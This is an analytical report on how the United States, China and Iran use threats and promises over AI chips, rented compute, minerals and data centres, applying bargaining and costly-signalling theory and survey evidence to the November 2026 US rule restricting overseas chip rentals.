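# Coercive signalling and bargaining over AI compute and infrastructure between rival states

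## What states threaten and promise when they bargain over AI compute

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's advanced chips outside the United States and from obtaining them through Singapore and several other countries. China's Ministry of Commerce said the next day that it would take countermeasures "if the US persists" and asked for consultation in the same statement, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

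Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres, and a few companies and countries supply nearly all of it. A government that controls part of that supply can threaten to withhold it. One that doesn't can threaten to cut off something else, or threaten the data centres themselves. Either can also promise restraint. The two main cases so far are the contest between the United States and China over chips and Iran's threats against data centres in the Gulf. Companies take part in both because they own most of the hardware.

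### Coercion, reassurance and denial

Coercion means threatening harm or loss to change what another actor chooses to do. Deterrence is coercion meant to keep an actor from doing something it has not yet done. Compellence is coercion meant to make an actor do something, or stop something it is already doing.

China's hold over critical minerals is an example of deterrence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding that helped sustain the US-China trade truce. Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions, and Chinese critical minerals would keep flowing. Nobody had to state the threat that new chip curbs might stop the minerals. In Beijing's view, the November rule broke this understanding. The ministry's warning was therefore an attempt at compellence, because Beijing wanted Washington to give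 up a rule it had already issued. If the ministry had published the same sentence a week earlier, it would have been deterrence. The timing matters because a government can give way to deterrence by doing nothing, but has to reverse itself in public to give way to compellence.

Reassurance is a signal that the sender will not do harm if the other side complies or holds back. Under the truce, China suspended its restrictions on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until November 2027, and its curbs on rare earths until 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. This reassurance is guarded, because American buyers can get the minerals but know when the curbs could return.

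A coercive threat must come with some reassurance, because a target that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to give way. Denial needs no reassurance, because it aims to weaken a rival whatever the rival does. Towards China, the November rule looks more like denial, although China's foreign ministry called it "a typical act of economic coercion", as quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Washington will review licence applications case by case and has stated no criteria for approving them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which welcomes the rule, measures its value in months of delay to China's compute. The rule is also compellence towards data-centre operators abroad that already serve Chinese customers, because they have ninety days to get a licence or face export restrictions themselves.

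Denial can later become coercion, when a government offers to relax a restriction it imposed to slow a rival in exchange for concessions. The tacit deal over minerals was similar, except that it involved restrictions Washington had not yet written.

### The layers of compute and who controls them

Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. States bargain mostly over a few of these: chips, the plants that make them, data centres, electricity, trained models and rented access to compute.

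Nvidia, a Californian company, has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, according to Edward Fishman in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the leading AI chips, and their fast memory depends on SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as summarised in La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*. The most advanced chip plants depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, to print circuits onto silicon. China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, which chips and data centres both need.

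No government has this whole chain on its territory, but American law applies to much of it. The November rule also closed a route that let chip plants clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. ChinaTalk, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that TSMC and Samsung, neither of which is American, soon began to pause shipments to Chinese companies including ByteDance and Baidu.

The company that owns a data centre is often based in a different country from the one that hosts it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that hardware is outside the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that a host government can tax a data centre, inspect it and make its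 operator work with local partners, but does not automatically control the models that run there. Liu and Turobov find the same split between ownership and location along the whole supply chain. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain and Swiss territory hosts one, while Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnamese territory hosts four. They say neither ownership nor location is enough by itself to establish government control. A threat from the host state therefore differs from a threat from the owner's home state, even when both concern the same data centre.

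Electricity is the layer of AI infrastructure where China is strongest. In 2024 it generated nearly two and a half times as much as the United States, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that it has more than enough to run every chip it can plausibly make. A state mostly controls its own grid, so rivals have less leverage over its electricity than over its chips, but they still have some. The United States imports most of its large transformers, and many critical parts for them come from China. Countries that run data centres on imported oil and gas depend on shipping lanes such as the Strait of Hormuz.

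A customer who rents access to compute sends work over the internet to chips that somebody else owns, perhaps in another country. Rentals appeal to a coercing state because the provider can cut off access at any time and restore it just as quickly, whereas a chip stays with the buyer once delivered. The state can therefore renew both the threat and the promise month after month.

States can also bargain over access to trained models. Developers in the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and those in China produced 30, according to the Stanford index. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a country's access, but it loses most of that power if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because it cannot take them back. It keeps a little power because models become outdated quickly and users still want the next version.

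### How much compute each side has

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025, and 14% were in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, drawing on customs records, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes for itself. The two estimates are close despite their different methods, which is some reason to trust them.

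Both figures count chips by location, so they miss the chips that Chinese companies use abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that rented machines abroad supply about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models. That third equals roughly 1.2 million Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts use as a standard unit of compute. ChinaTalk cautions that these numbers are illustrative. Smuggling is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

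China cannot yet make up the difference at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

American technology companies also spend far more than their Chinese rivals. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the biggest American companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters that year, about 2% of US GDP, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. By October the projection had risen. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of about $764 billion for the five large American companies and $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The forecast is reported second-hand, so the ratio of seven or eight to one is only a rough guide.

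These totals go out of date quickly. World computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to the Stanford index, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity of newly sold chips has been doubling every nine months. At rates close to these, a country that kept all its chips but received no more would lose over half its share of world compute within a year. A threat to stop future deliveries therefore has force even against a country with a large stock of chips.

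### Why concentration gives leverage

The standard account of this kind of power comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), who observe that global business networks do not spread out evenly. Newcomers connect to whichever firm already has the most connections, because its service is worth more, costs less or teaches them more, and over time a few hubs handle most of the traffic. Nobody designs the hubs as weapons, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it as one, which Farrell and Newman call weaponised interdependence.

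A state that controls a hub can use it against adversaries in two ways. In the chokepoint effect, the state cuts an adversary off from the hub or penalises use of the hub. In the panopticon effect, the state reads the information that passes through the hub to learn what its adversaries are doing. Withholding chips is an example of the chokepoint effect. The November rule has an element of the panopticon effect, since overseas data centres must now answer questions about who their customers are.

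In Farrell and Newman's account, a state needs both hubs on its territory and domestic institutions that let it give those hubs orders. They compare the messaging system that banks use for international transfers with the internet. The United States and its allies could oblige the messaging system both to hand over information and to exclude other countries. Washington could also oblige American internet companies to hand over information, but it had no institution through which to demand that they cut whole countries off. For chips, it does have such an institution in export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to certain recipients.

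Fishman argues that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, and that leading the market isn't enough. Phillips-Robins and colleagues seem to disagree. They liken a country that hosts AI infrastructure to a member of the oil cartel OPEC, and think that even a single-digit share of world supply would be enough to inflict real harm if its holder could credibly take it offline. I think both can be right, because they describe different threats.

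A government needs a near monopoly to cut off one particular country, because otherwise the target will buy from somebody else. A tight market is enough to hurt everybody at once, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom Farrell and Newman set out to answer, doubted that such leverage lasts. They held that interdependence makes both sides vulnerable and that lopsided networks even out as rivals fill the gaps. The record on compute gives them some support. China has its own chokepoint in minerals. When the November rule came out, shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%, The Business Times reports, as investors bet that the curbs would send customers to domestic suppliers. But the two sides need not be equally vulnerable. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, and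 Huawei's output suggests that China will take years to fill this gap.

### What counts as a signal, and what the signals are about

Signals include threats to strike a data centre or cut off its supplies, as well as other statements, offers, disclosures and commitments. Rules also count, even though a licensing rule takes something away while showing what a government is prepared to take. Actual strikes and cyberattacks are not signals, though they change how seriously people take the next threat.

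Access to compute is the most familiar subject of these threats and promises, and companies send signals about it as well as governments. ChinaTalk reports that Tencent was to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle, reportedly for five years, but that Oracle called off the deal at the start of November 2026 after US officials objected. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* warns that a company in this position may coerce others on its own account, or its home government may coerce it into serving foreign policy.

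States also make threats and promises about the safety of infrastructure. Iran's military has publicly threatened AI sites in the Gulf, including OpenAI's Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Such a threat can cost its target money even before any attack if it slows construction. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay reduces the value of a 100-megawatt American data centre worth roughly $10 billion by about $550 million. They also cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after fighting broke out, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. The war as a whole drove that increase, so it is hard to say how much the threats against data centres added.

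A third subject is what a state's models can do. Outsiders can roughly count chips from customs records and satellite pictures, but they cannot see a model's abilities from outside, so governments can reveal, exaggerate or hide them. Governments can also publish findings about a rival's models. Heffernan mentions a joint US-British assessment that found Kimi K3, a Chinese model, well below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. Such a finding helps people who defend networks, and it also publicises an American lead.

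Finally, states make threats and promises about how they will use their models, such as whether they will attack a rival's networks with them or keep a human in charge of certain weapons. The other side has the least evidence for judging these promises, because they concern future conduct, which no shipment or test result can settle. American and Chinese officials were due to hold their first dialogue on AI safety in Shenzhen the same week the chip rule came out.

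## What makes a threat or a promise believable

In a fight over compute, American companies lose customers, Chinese companies lose chips, and factories in both countries may lose supplies. The two governments could avoid these losses by agreeing at the outset to whatever terms the fight would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states so often fail to do this even when both are rational. His model of war also suits any other contest that harms both sides and ends by dividing what they wanted.

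### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B both want the same pool of advanced chips, which data centres in other countries rent out. Let the whole pool be worth 1. The states can agree on a split, or they can contest the pool with bans, pressure on suppliers and retaliation. For simplicity, the winner of the contest takes everything, and A wins with probability p. The contest reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, in the same units as the pool's value.

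A can expect p − a from the contest, so it prefers any deal that gives it more than that. B can expect 1 − p − b, so it prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + b. Both therefore do better with any split that gives A between p − a and p + b than with the contest. The width of this bargaining range is a + b, the total the contest would waste.

If A has a 60% chance of winning the pool, and fighting would make A lose the equivalent of 10% of it and B 15%, both would prefer any split that gives A between 50% and 75% to fighting. A would rather fight than take 45%, and B would rather fight than let A have 80%. Within that range, they will still argue about where to settle.

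A threat works by moving the ends of the bargaining range. Say B can threaten to stop its mineral exports, which would raise A's cost from 0.1 to 0.3. A would then accept as little as 0.3 of the pool. The threat makes possible some deals that A would have refused before, though it doesn't guarantee B a better deal. If stopping the exports would hurt B too, the top of the range also rises, and A can hold out for more. The range moves only if A believes B would stop the exports.

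The model assumes that the states can divide what they are fighting over. Compute fits this assumption well, because a government can license chips by quantity, by type or by the month. It fits less well with the model's assumption that the pool stays the same size, because the world's computing capacity grows so fast that a deal over shares soon covers a very different quantity of chips.

### Private information and bluffing

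If there is always a deal that both sides prefer, something must be stopping them when they fail to find it. One of Fearon's two explanations is that each state knows things about itself that the other doesn't, and has reason to lie about them.

Suppose the numbers are the same, except that B's cost is either 0.15 or 0.05, and only B knows which. The cost could be low because B would suffer little, or because B wants the chips so badly that the suffering hardly matters. Bargaining scholars call B resolved when its cost is low, and a resolved B will let A have at most 0.65.

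A could ask for 0.65 and be sure of getting it, or it could ask for 0.75. A high-cost B would accept the larger demand, but a resolved B would fight, and A would then get 0.5 on average. The larger demand gives A more on average whenever A thinks B is more than 60% likely to have the high cost. At 70%, A can expect 0.675 from it, but A also takes a 30% risk of a contest that leaves both states worse off, even though neither has made a mistake.

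The contest could be avoided if A knew B's true cost, but B can't convey it just by stating it, because a high-cost B would also claim to be resolved. A high-cost B keeps 0.35 of the pool if A thinks it is resolved, and only 0.25 if A knows the truth, so A learns nothing from what B says. Similarly, Beijing has an interest in claiming that Chinese companies can manage without Nvidia whether or not they can, and Washington has an interest in playing down the loss of Chinese gallium. Either government could support its claim by disclosing its records, but that would also show its rival where the shortages are.

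Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem. A deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot prove that it won't. For example, that side may expect to become much stronger. Better information about costs does not solve this problem.

### Four kinds of costly signal

To convince a doubter, a resolved state needs a costly signal, meaning an act or statement that would be too costly for an insincere sender to copy. Fearon described two kinds in 1997. Quek (2020) added two more in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards.

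| | Same cost whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Paid later | Installment costs | Tied hands |

A state sinks a cost when it pays at once and cannot get the money back. Beijing would do this if it made Chinese companies forfeit their deposits on Nvidia chips before talks about an American chip rule. What Washington learns from this depends on the size of the cost. Suppose that getting rid of the rule is worth 10 to a Chinese government that really would retaliate and 4 to one that is bluffing, and that Washington will drop the rule if it sees the signal. Both governments would pay a cost of 3 and neither would pay 12, so Washington couldn't tell them apart in either case. At a cost of 6, only the resolved government would pay, because it would come out 4 ahead while the bluffer would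 lose 2. Washington can therefore tell them apart only if the cost is between 4 and 10, and a resolved government has no reason to pay much more than 4.

These limits depend on the chance of success. If Washington would drop the rule only half the time, the concession's expected value is 5 for one kind of government and 2 for the other, so the informative costs lie between 2 and 5. Washington also needs to know roughly what the concession is worth to each kind of government, which is difficult.

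A state ties its hands when it ensures that breaking its word later would hurt it. An American president could announce on television that any new curb on minerals will end every licence to sell chips to China. The announcement could hurt only a president who was bluffing, because one who meant it would never have to back down. A state that means what it says should therefore tie its hands as tightly as it can. Fearon suspected that this makes a half-hearted signal worse than it looks, because it suggests that the sender didn't dare to send a stronger one. In November, China warned that it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, but it named no measure or deadline. Almost any later step would fulfil that warning, so it tied Beijing's hands very little.

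Fearon's 1997 model suggests that tying hands also carries a greater risk of war than sinking costs. If both governments have promised their publics not to give way, neither can easily accept a deal inside the bargaining range, even once each understands how resolved the other is.

Installment costs are payments that fall due in the future whatever the other side does. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad. Building it is a sunk cost, and running it is an installment cost, which Quek puts at roughly $260 million a year for a base with 20 warheads. The equivalent for compute would be a permanent staff of American inspectors who visit overseas data centres to check who is renting the chips. Paying their salaries would show that Washington meant to keep enforcing its rules. But a later government could dismiss the inspectors, so sceptics will discount the signal unless something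 else, such as a law, secures the funding.

Reducible costs are costs that the sender pays now and recovers, in full or in part, if it carries out its threat. For example, Washington could buy two years' supply of gallium and antimony before issuing a chip rule. The stockpile would be expensive, but it would save money if China responded to the rule by stopping exports. The purchase would therefore make the threat cheaper to carry out and easier to believe.

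During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. This reduced what the United States stood to lose in a war without helping it win one. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. The report was among the last pieces of intelligence Khrushchev received before he wrote to propose a settlement. Preparing for a conflict can also reduce the political damage it would do to a government. A government that raises taxes to subsidise chip plants may be unpopular until a cut-off in supply shows that the plants were needed.

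Most real signals mix several of these costs, and pure sunk costs are rare. American chip companies and cloud providers lose business every month that the November rule stays in force, which is an installment cost. The rule is also public, so withdrawing it would be embarrassing, which ties Washington's hands to some extent. A stockpile is also ambiguous, because a state that prepares for a cut-off may be showing that it will stand firm if provoked, or may be getting ready to start a cut-off itself.

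### How people respond to costly threats

All this theory assumes that the receiver notices the cost and draws the right conclusion. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested this with games that people played for money, either online or in a laboratory with participants from MIT. Senders were randomly given high or low resolve and could pay to strengthen a threat. Quek chose the price so that, in theory, only senders with high resolve would pay it. Those senders did pay more often, roughly as the theory predicts, but receivers gave way just as often to senders who had paid nothing as to those who had paid. Threats that cost nothing deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% in the laboratory.

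One possible reason is that the price was low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Quek therefore ran four survey experiments in December 2017 with 1,707 American adults, and varied the price. Everyone read about a Country X that threatens war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. Each participant learned about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10, and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

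| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds, a small cost did not make the threat more believable. The ratings dipped slightly, although the dips could be chance. A large sunk cost or tightly tied hands made the threat more believable. For installment costs, the difference between paying 10 and paying nothing was too small to rule out chance, perhaps because people discount future payments. Only reducible costs raised the ratings when both small and large.

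The first column of the table is a reason for caution about the apparently strong result for reducible costs. All four threats in it cost nothing, and Quek assigned people to them at random, so the ratings should be about the same, but they run from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone must have moved ratings by more than a point, which is more than most of the effects in the table. At a cost of 10, reducible costs and tied hands scored almost the same, so reducible costs look more powerful mainly because they started from a lower base. The safer conclusion is that small gestures achieve little. For compute, these probably include fines, fees and cancelled orders that are tiny next to the hundreds of billions of dollars the industry spends each year.

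Leaders usually tie their hands through audience costs, the political damage they suffer at home if they make a threat and back down. These costs work as a signal only if the other country knows about them. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this on 1,404 Americans with a story modelled on Iran's threats against American bases in the Middle East. In one version, a foreign leader threatened to remove a base by force and then did nothing, while in the other the leader made no threat. Participants who read about the empty threat were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think that the leader's own people approved.

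The participants did not think democracies make more believable threats, although political scientists have often assumed they do because voters can remove a leader who backs down. The drop was 27 points for a democracy and 30 for a dictatorship, and a threat raised their expectation of an attack about equally in both cases. If officials think the same way, Beijing and Tehran can commit themselves to a threat about as credibly as Washington can.

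History gives some reason to doubt that officials consider audience costs. According to Quek, the historian Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs mattered much in any of them. Takei and colleagues point out that crises that break out are a skewed sample, because a target that takes audience costs seriously may give way before a crisis begins. However, the survey asked people directly what a foreign public would think of its leader, whereas an official in a real crisis has to think of that question unprompted.

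### Why promises are harder to believe than threats

The steps a state takes to strengthen a threat can weaken the promise that has to go with it. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* calls this the assurance dilemma.

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro measured the effect in a survey of 1,028 Americans. Participants read that China demanded recognition of its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and promised peaceful relations in return. When the story described China as militarily superior in the region, belief in its threat rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and belief in its promise fell by about 0.2. When the story described China as having kept an earlier deal with Vietnam, belief in the promise rose by about 0.35 points and belief in the threat stayed the same. Participants who read about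 the kept deal were also about 13% less willing to resist.

The United States' hold on the chip supply makes its threats easy to believe, but it also gives Beijing reason to suspect that one concession will only lead to another demand. A record of restraint would help ease that suspicion. By this reasoning, the November rule made Washington's promises harder to believe, because Beijing saw it as a breach of the tacit truce over minerals.

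In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) goes further and argues that promises of restraint are generally harder to make believable than threats. A state that is bargaining wants to seem more at odds with its rival than it is, so that the rival will offer more, while a state that wants to reassure has to seem less at odds than the rival fears.

The difference matters because it affects what an honest state has to give up to be believed. A resolved state can often tie its hands with a public threat without losing anything, and if it buys weapons to show resolve, it can use them. Reassurance usually means giving up something useful. Washington could reassure Beijing by selling it advanced chips freely, and Beijing could reassure Washington by dismantling the licensing system through which it controls mineral exports. Each would then be more exposed if it had misjudged the other.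 Even a government with no hostile plans may refuse that risk, which makes it look just like a hostile one. Yoder bases this argument on the signals that scholars have described so far, and accepts that how often states use each kind is an empirical question.

A state's promises become harder to believe as its power grows. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, so its early cooperation proves little about its intentions. Its threats, however, become more believable, because it will be readier to fight as it grows stronger.

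The last difference is which issue a signal concerns. In bargaining, states have reason to be honest about what they want most. If Beijing told Washington that it cared more about buying foreign memory chips than about renting Nvidia's processors, it would give up most of its chance of getting the processors. That sacrifice would make the statement believable even though it was cheap talk, the term for statements that take no resources to make. In the 1960s the United States made its commitment to Berlin more convincing by admitting that it would not fight over Czechoslovakia.

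A state that is trying to reassure a rival has the opposite incentive, which is to blame any unfriendly act on an issue the rival cares little about. Washington can say that a chip rule is only about military uses, but Beijing cannot easily check whether the real aim is to slow the whole Chinese economy. China's chip purchases raise the same doubt in Washington.

Voters punish broken promises less reliably than they punish empty threats. Experiments have given mixed results on whether voters mind a leader going back on a commitment to peace. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival if the United States gained by it.

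Foreign opinion may help make a promise believable, since a state that breaks one may be trusted less abroad. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also learned that the build-up went against the country's earlier commitment to peace. This lowered the share who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan the fall was 5 points, which could be chance, but a finer four-point scale showed a small, statistically significant loss of trust.

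Takei's comparison is cleaner than the one by Cebul and colleagues, in which the China that broke its word had also behaved more aggressively. In Takei's survey the build-up was the same either way, and only the broken commitment differed. The damage was narrow, though, as people who had read about the broken commitment were about as willing as the others to work with either government on shared problems. The survey shows that a rival loses some trust after breaking a promise, but not that the prospect of this loss makes anyone more likely to believe the promise beforehand, which is what a government needs when it offers to keep chips or minerals flowing.

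*Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) suggests that a rival starts at a disadvantage anyway. Americans in the experiment took it as good evidence of hostility when a country mobilised a small part of its army, but they doubted a country's friendly intentions even when it withdrew a large part of its forces. If governments react the same way, one new chip rule could undo the effect of many licences. However, nearly all the participants in these studies were ordinary Americans, and there is little comparable evidence on how Chinese or Iranian officials interpret an American promise.

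### Evidence from nuclear programmes

Actual disputes between states offer a check on the surveys. *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty* (Fuhrmann 2015), an unpublished conference paper, looks at countries that could make the material for nuclear weapons but had not openly tested one. Other states have to guess what such a country intends, because the same plants can make fuel for power stations or for bombs. A large stock of AI chips creates a similar problem, because the same chips can train commercial or military models.

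Fuhrmann tested whether other states respond to three costly signals: a public statement that a country will build a nuclear bomb, membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and heavy investment in nuclear power, which makes a peaceful purpose more plausible. If they do respond, they should start more military disputes with countries that say they will build a bomb, and fewer with countries that join the treaty or invest heavily in nuclear power. The raw figures for 1945 to 2000 fit this pattern. Countries that had said they would build a bomb were about twice as likely to become targets, and treaty members were about 40% less likely. But once Fuhrmann controlled for other influences, such as distance, military strength and past conflict, none of the three signals had a statistically significant effect.

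That is weaker evidence against costly signals than it sounds. The estimate for treaty membership is so imprecise that it is consistent with the odds of a dispute being anywhere from about 45% lower to about 60% higher. Many of the disputes also had nothing to do with nuclear plants. Fuhrmann ran a separate test on only the cases in which a state attacked nuclear plants or seriously considered it, and again found no effect, but there were only about 40 such cases.

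The target's leader mattered more than the signals did. A country whose leader had once been a rebel was 67% more likely to become a target than a similar country whose leader had not, perhaps because other governments expect former rebels to break rules. When Fuhrmann looked only at pairs of established rivals, the group that the United States and China would belong to, neither the leader's past nor any of the three signals made a measurable difference.

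## Withholding chips and rented computing power

American chip controls are a more direct test of these ideas than old nuclear disputes. Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, has twice loosened the restrictions for particular chips, and in November 2026 extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Whether the controls can change Beijing's behaviour depends on what Washington withholds and what China could do to get it back.

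### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses chip exports, including some between other countries. Every plant that makes advanced chips uses some American equipment, and in 2022 BIS used this fact to claim authority over the chips themselves, as Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* explains. A Taiwanese company may therefore need a BIS license to sell an AI server to a Malaysian one.

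Until November, the controls did not clearly cover Chinese companies that used chips over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of AI chips as data centres there began renting them to Chinese customers. BIS (2026) presents the new rule, in force since 19 November, as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions in this way.

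The main control applies worldwide. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

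TPP is the US regulatory measure of a chip's power: roughly its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* works out how many of each chip it takes to cross the threshold:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
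|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because TPP doesn't measure memory, which is where the H200 is better. The threshold is fixed, so crossing it takes fewer chips with each new generation. Four of Nvidia's current racks, each with 72 B300 chips, are enough.

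This is a very low limit. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent computing power equal to 1.2 million H100s for advanced work, about 1,600 times the limit. BIS also counts the total computing power that all covered companies receive, whether at one data centre or across several that work as a single system. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by renting 400 H100s to each of two Chinese customers, or by splitting one customer's chips between two linked buildings.

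Suppose a Malaysian operator orders 1,000 H200s. Malaysia is one of five countries, with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to China, so the seller needs a licence whoever the operator's customers are. If the buyer were an American company, the seller could send BIS monthly reports instead of getting this licence.

The seller also has to find out who will use the chips. If 800 of them will serve Tencent, the worldwide control also applies, and that control has no exemption for American operators, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the operator signs up Tencent only after the chips arrive, the operator itself needs a licence, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer even though no chip moves.

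Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

The rule has two large gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with this. It also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos users see. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, earns 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If BIS interprets the exemption broadly, much of that business could continue.

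The effect on Chinese developers could still be large. Lin writes that a person familiar with Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, told reporters that the company's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10% of rentals that the rule stops sets back the growth of China's most advanced computing clusters by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

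### How Washington detects evasion

BIS cannot watch what each chip in Johor is doing, so a seller must obtain the checks that the data centre has run on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide these, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that sellers must look out for middlemen, such as a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company.

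Trained models can also contain evidence of evasion. ChinaTalk reports that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The signs are numerical patterns in the models' published weights, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Washington has never approved Blackwell chips for sale to China, so the developers must have rented or smuggled them. The patterns can't show which. Until November the difference mattered a great deal, because companies widely believed that renting was legal. Developers can avoid this test by keeping their weights private.

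Large rental sites are easier to find. Three data centres in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Smuggling through middlemen is harder to catch. Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, is under criminal investigation in the United States. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence, in indictments and news reports, that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had reached China or gone missing by the end of 2025, and most of that evidence emerged after the chips had gone.

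The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over such rentals, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule without it. An operator that expects a court to share that doubt has less reason to give up its Chinese customers.

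BIS also says that a 2023 rule already required a licence for chips going to a data centre where a Chinese company was to use more than half of the computing power. The agency tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deals contestable. The claims weaken the incentive to comply, because an operator that drops its Chinese customers by February may still face punishment for having served them.

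Washington may also be unwilling to enforce the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, and WilmerHale takes this announcement as a sign of disagreement within the government. A week later, according to ChinaTalk, President Trump pressured Nvidia's board into bringing back Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for sales to China.

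### When withholding chips is a threat and when it is denial

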